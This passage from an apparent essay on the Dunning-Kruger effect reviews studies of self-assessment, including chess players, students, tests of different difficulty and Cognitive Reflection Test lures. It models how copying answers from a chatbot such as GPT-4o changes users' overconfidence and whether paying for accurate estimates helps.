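Chess provides even better feedback than bridge, since every tournament player has a public rating that changes with each result. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 players, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. They put their own ability 89 points above their ratings, which implies they would outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly 2 to 1. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and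 top players were about right. A year later, only 11% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they thought they deserved.

These players presumably know their ratings, so they could easily win a prize for stating them. They dispute whether the ratings reflect their ability. Questions about ability or future results leave room for hope that a question about a finished test does not. Something similar may happen in classrooms, where students usually predict their results before an exam. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* found the usual pattern over four class tests, and *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback* found that practice tests did not remove students' prediction errors in a biology course.

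Paying for accuracy should therefore be more likely to work when people have had feedback and are estimating their score on a test they have already taken. Without feedback, they may not have a more accurate estimate to report, and before the test they can still hope to do well.

#### Telling ChatGPT users how good ChatGPT is

The most useful feedback for someone who copies answers from a chatbot is how often the chatbot is right. GPT-4o averaged 13.65 out of 20 on the questions Fernandes and colleagues used. If they had told the unpaid users this, and every user had then estimated their own score at 14, average overestimation would have fallen from 3.5 questions to 1.

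But the quartile gap would have grown from the actual 2.8 questions to 5.2. The lowest group, who averaged 10.8, would have overestimated by 3.2, and the highest, who all scored 16, would have underestimated by 2. The slope would have fallen to zero, and the noise parameter in the researchers' model would have risen far above 1. By all these measures, the Dunning-Kruger effect would have come back stronger because people had become more accurate. Payment could also strengthen the effect in this way if it prompted users to think about the chatbot's reliability.

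### Teaching people to solve the problems

Kruger and Dunning tried a more direct remedy in 1999, on the 140 students who had attempted the ten card puzzles. After the students had estimated their scores, a random half read a short packet on how to test the kind of rule used in the puzzles. The others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Then all the students went back through their tests and, without changing any answers, marked each one as right or wrong and estimated their score again.

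| Lowest-scoring quarter | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained (19 students)** | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| **Untrained (18 students)** | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The average score in this quarter was 0.3, so training removed most of the error. The students still overestimated their test performance, placing it at the 32nd percentile when it was around the 13th. Trained students in the top quarter, who had solved every puzzle, rightly became more confident.

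This is good evidence against the strong form of the unwillingness hypothesis. Nobody paid these students for accuracy, yet the weakest of them readily admitted to getting about one puzzle out of ten right. If they had given high estimates at first to save face, they should have done the same afterwards. A face-saving excuse alone would hardly account for such a large and accurate revision, though the packet may have given them one, since it is less embarrassing to fail at something before anyone has explained it.

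The untrained students' results give reason to doubt that paying for accuracy improves self-assessment. These students looked at each answer again and decided whether it was right, as an accuracy payment is supposed to make people do. Doing so made the weakest of them slightly more overconfident. A student who has misunderstood the rule will misunderstand it again on a second reading, and getting the same answer twice may reassure her.

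The experiment is less convincing as proof of the dual-burden account. All ten puzzles were of the same type, so a packet explaining how to solve that type worked almost like an answer key. Anyone could use it to mark their answers, so the experiment doesn't show that differences in insight had produced the pattern of estimates before people read the packet.

Kruger and Dunning also report a statistical analysis in which training worked by improving students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the lowest quarter, though, this ability and the estimated score were nearly the same measurement, so the analysis could hardly have come out differently. Untrained students in that quarter judged 3.5 of their ten answers correctly. Because almost all their answers were wrong, they must have thought that about 6.5 were right, which is close to their estimate of 6.3. Trained students judged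 9.3 correctly, so they must have thought that about one was right, which matches their estimate.

### Hard tests and easy tests

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) argued that low scorers look especially unaware only because researchers have used tests that feel easy. In three studies, as described by Ehrlinger and colleagues, they gave people easy or difficult versions of tasks such as trivia quizzes and a word game, then asked how they had done compared with others. People's estimates of their rank depended much more on the task's difficulty than on their performance. After an easy task, nearly everyone thought they were above average, so the best performers were right and the worst were badly wrong. After a hard task, nearly everyone thought they were below average, so the worst performers looked accurate and the best were far too modest.

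The four quarters of any class have average ranks of about 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. If everyone guesses 60 after an easy test, the bottom quarter is 47.5 points too high and the top quarter 27.5 too low. If everyone guesses 35 after a hard test, the bottom quarter is 22.5 too high and the top quarter 52.5 too low. On the hard test, the larger error is at the top instead of the bottom, but the quartile gap is 75 points both times. By that measure, difficulty doesn't weaken the Dunning-Kruger effect for ranks.

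Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the 1999 tests were not easy. Students averaged between 49% and 66% on the logic and grammar tests, and the lowest quarter still ranked themselves far too high. They also replied that low scorers misjudge their own scores as well as their ranks. Across four data sets, the lowest quarter thought they had answered 66% of the questions correctly when they had got 33% right. The highest quarter estimated 83% and scored 89%.

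They also calculated how people would have rated themselves if they had known the true scores but weighed them as before. If the lowest quarter had known their own scores, they would have placed themselves at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th. Their actual average was the 13th percentile, so this would have removed two-thirds of the error. If they had instead known the group's true average, they would have rated themselves even higher, at about the 63rd percentile, because they had overestimated other people's scores too.

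This answers the claim that low scorers are mainly wrong about other people, but it doesn't show that they are worse than others at judging themselves. If everyone in a class guessed 66%, the bottom quarter would also be badly wrong. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* notes that people tend to overestimate their scores most on hard tasks and their ranks most on easy ones. A harder test can therefore make low scorers look more realistic about their rank and less realistic about their score.

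Payment may make the test feel harder. Someone who works longer on each question may notice more complications and conclude that she did badly. If paid people at every level lowered their rank estimates for this reason, the lowest scorers would seem to judge themselves more accurately and the highest scorers less accurately. A researcher who reported only the bottom quarter would wrongly conclude that payment had improved self-assessment.

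### Tempting wrong answers

The questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test, such as the one about the bat and the ball, have tempting wrong answers. *Intuitive Errors Predict Overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) studied how these answers affect people's estimates of their own scores. It followed a 2017 study by Pennycook and colleagues that used eight such questions. In that study, the lowest scorers got 1.4 right on average but estimated 4.8, while the highest scorers slightly underestimated themselves.

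Coutinho and colleagues gave seven questions to 169 women at a university in Abu Dhabi and sorted the wrong answers into tempting mistakes and ordinary ones. For example, if the question is what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place, "first" is the tempting mistake and "fourth" would be an ordinary one. The table shows the sum of each group's correct answers and tempting mistakes.

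| | People | Correct | Tempting mistakes | Sum of the two | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest scorers** | 70 | 0.56 | 4.21 | 4.77 | 4.81 |
| **Second group** | 50 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 4.82 | 4.94 |
| **Third group** | 37 | 3.00 | 2.35 | 5.35 | 4.68 |
| **Highest scorers** | 12 | 4.25 | 1.67 | 5.92 | 5.25 |

The lowest scorers' average estimate was almost exactly the sum of their correct answers and their tempting mistakes, as if they had counted every tempting mistake as correct and recognised every ordinary one. The two highest-scoring groups estimated less than this sum, as if they had doubted some of their tempting answers.

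The match may be partly coincidence, because all four groups estimated about five out of seven. That is roughly 70%, which is also what the highest and lowest scorers in Kruger and Dunning's class guessed on the logic test, and people may regard it as a normal result. Among the lowest scorers, the sum explained only 6% of the differences between individual estimates.

In the paper's main analysis, tempting mistakes predict overestimation better than ordinary mistakes do. But every mistake lowers the score, so it adds one point to overestimation unless the person lowers her estimate. Across the whole sample, each tempting mistake went with 1.00 points of overestimation and each ordinary mistake with 0.84. People therefore didn't lower their estimates at all for a tempting mistake, and lowered them by about 0.16 for an ordinary one. The direction fits the theory, but the 0.16 is not clearly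 different from zero. The test's reliability was also only 0.36, so who counted as a low scorer depended heavily on luck.

Coutinho and colleagues suggest that low scorers rely more on how easily an answer came to them, whereas better reasoners are more suspicious of easy answers and check them. If so, payment could help by prompting low scorers to check too, since many of these answers are simple to check. There is some evidence that people have doubts they could act on. De Neys and colleagues found that people who gave the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question were about 82% confident in it, compared with 97% on a version without the trap.

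Payment should therefore help more on these questions than on the card puzzles, where a second look made weak students more confident. In the experiment by Neyse and colleagues, payment did not reduce overestimation on such questions, but the students learned about the prize too late to check their answers. Announcing the prize beforehand would be a better test, though people who checked their answers would also correct some mistakes and raise their scores.

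### Copying answers from an AI

Using a chatbot changes several of these conditions at once. For example, two people who would score 6 and 14 out of 20 on their own might each copy GPT-4o's answers to a random share of the questions. GPT-4o gets 13.65 right on average.

| Share of answers copied | Weaker user's average score | Stronger user's average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
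| **Half** | 9.8 | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| **80%** | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 |
| **All** | 13.65 | 13.65 | 0 |

Copying narrows the spread of scores because both people hand in more of the same work. It also weakens the link between a user's own skill and her score. When both work alone, the weaker one almost never gets the higher score. If both copy 80% and the chatbot's mistakes fall at random, she gets it about a quarter of the time, and much of the difference between low and high scorers is due to luck.

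The chatbot also gives weak and strong reasoners the same reason to feel confident. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the tempting answer fools weak reasoners more than strong ones. But a chatbot's wrong answer may come with an explanation as fluent as the one for a right answer, and a strong reasoner has to solve the problem herself to reject it. If she doesn't, she will overestimate her score for the same reason as everyone else, despite her skill. This fits the fairly uniform bias that Fernandes and colleagues inferred for ChatGPT users. It may also explain why the 50 pence payment had so little effect, because it would have had to persuade strong reasoners to do the work they were using the chatbot to avoid.

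#### When users work alone again

Taking the chatbot away should bring back the Dunning-Kruger effect without any payment. Scores would spread out again, and the weakest users' scores would fall the most. If former ChatGPT users then judged themselves the way people working alone did in the paid experiment, the quartile gap would return to about 6 questions.

The gap could be larger if participants had come to think of the chatbot's results as their own. In the extreme case, they would all still estimate 17, the average estimate among paid ChatGPT users, while their scores averaged just under 10. The average overestimate would then be about 7 questions, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters would be the full difference in their scores, roughly 9 questions. But people who get stuck on several problems in a row while working without help are likely to notice, so the true figure is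 probably somewhere in between.

#### When users choose whether to ask

Fernandes and colleagues required all participants to consult ChatGPT on every question. If participants could choose when to consult it, the result would depend on whether those who need help know that they need it.

Two weak reasoners might each score 6 without help. One knows her limits, copies all the chatbot's answers and scores about 14. The other thinks she is good at logic, ignores the chatbot and scores 6, but estimates 14. Sorting people by score puts only the second woman at the bottom. The lowest quarter would then contain mostly people who had overrated themselves, because their overconfidence kept them from asking the chatbot. The Dunning-Kruger effect would be strong, even if weak reasoners as a whole were quite realistic about their ability.

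If nearly all weak reasoners asked AI for help, scores would bunch together as before and the effect would be small. An experimenter could tell the two situations apart by first testing everyone's skill without AI and sorting people by that score instead.

Paying for accurate self-estimates might also change who asks the chatbot for help. Someone who knows roughly how often the chatbot is right can predict her score better by copying all of its answers than by relying on her own uncertain reasoning. Payment could then make estimates more accurate by encouraging people to monitor their own reasoning less.

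#### When the AI is nearly always right

Newer models are much better at reasoning than GPT-4o. With a chatbot that got 97% of these questions right, people who copied every answer would average 19.4 out of 20. If they still estimated 17, they would underestimate themselves by more than two questions. The overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues found would become underconfidence without any change in how people judged themselves.

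Users would more likely learn to expect a nearly perfect score. Anyone who guessed 20 would be exactly right about 54% of the time and within one question about 88% of the time. An accuracy payment would go to almost everyone who trusted the chatbot, whether or not they had read its answers.

The remaining low scorers would mostly be people who had overruled the chatbot. Someone who replaced five of its answers with her own and got two of those five right would average about 16.6, but she might well think she had improved on the chatbot and scored 20. A few such people could show a pronounced Dunning-Kruger effect while everyone else estimated their own scores almost exactly.

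Researchers could make the questions harder until the new model also got about a third of them wrong. But the inattention hypothesis assumes that strong reasoners can catch the AI's mistakes if they have a reason to look, and a better model's remaining mistakes will tend to be harder for anyone to spot. So payment can bring back the effect in the way the hypothesis describes only while the AI still makes mistakes that good reasoners would notice and poor ones would miss.
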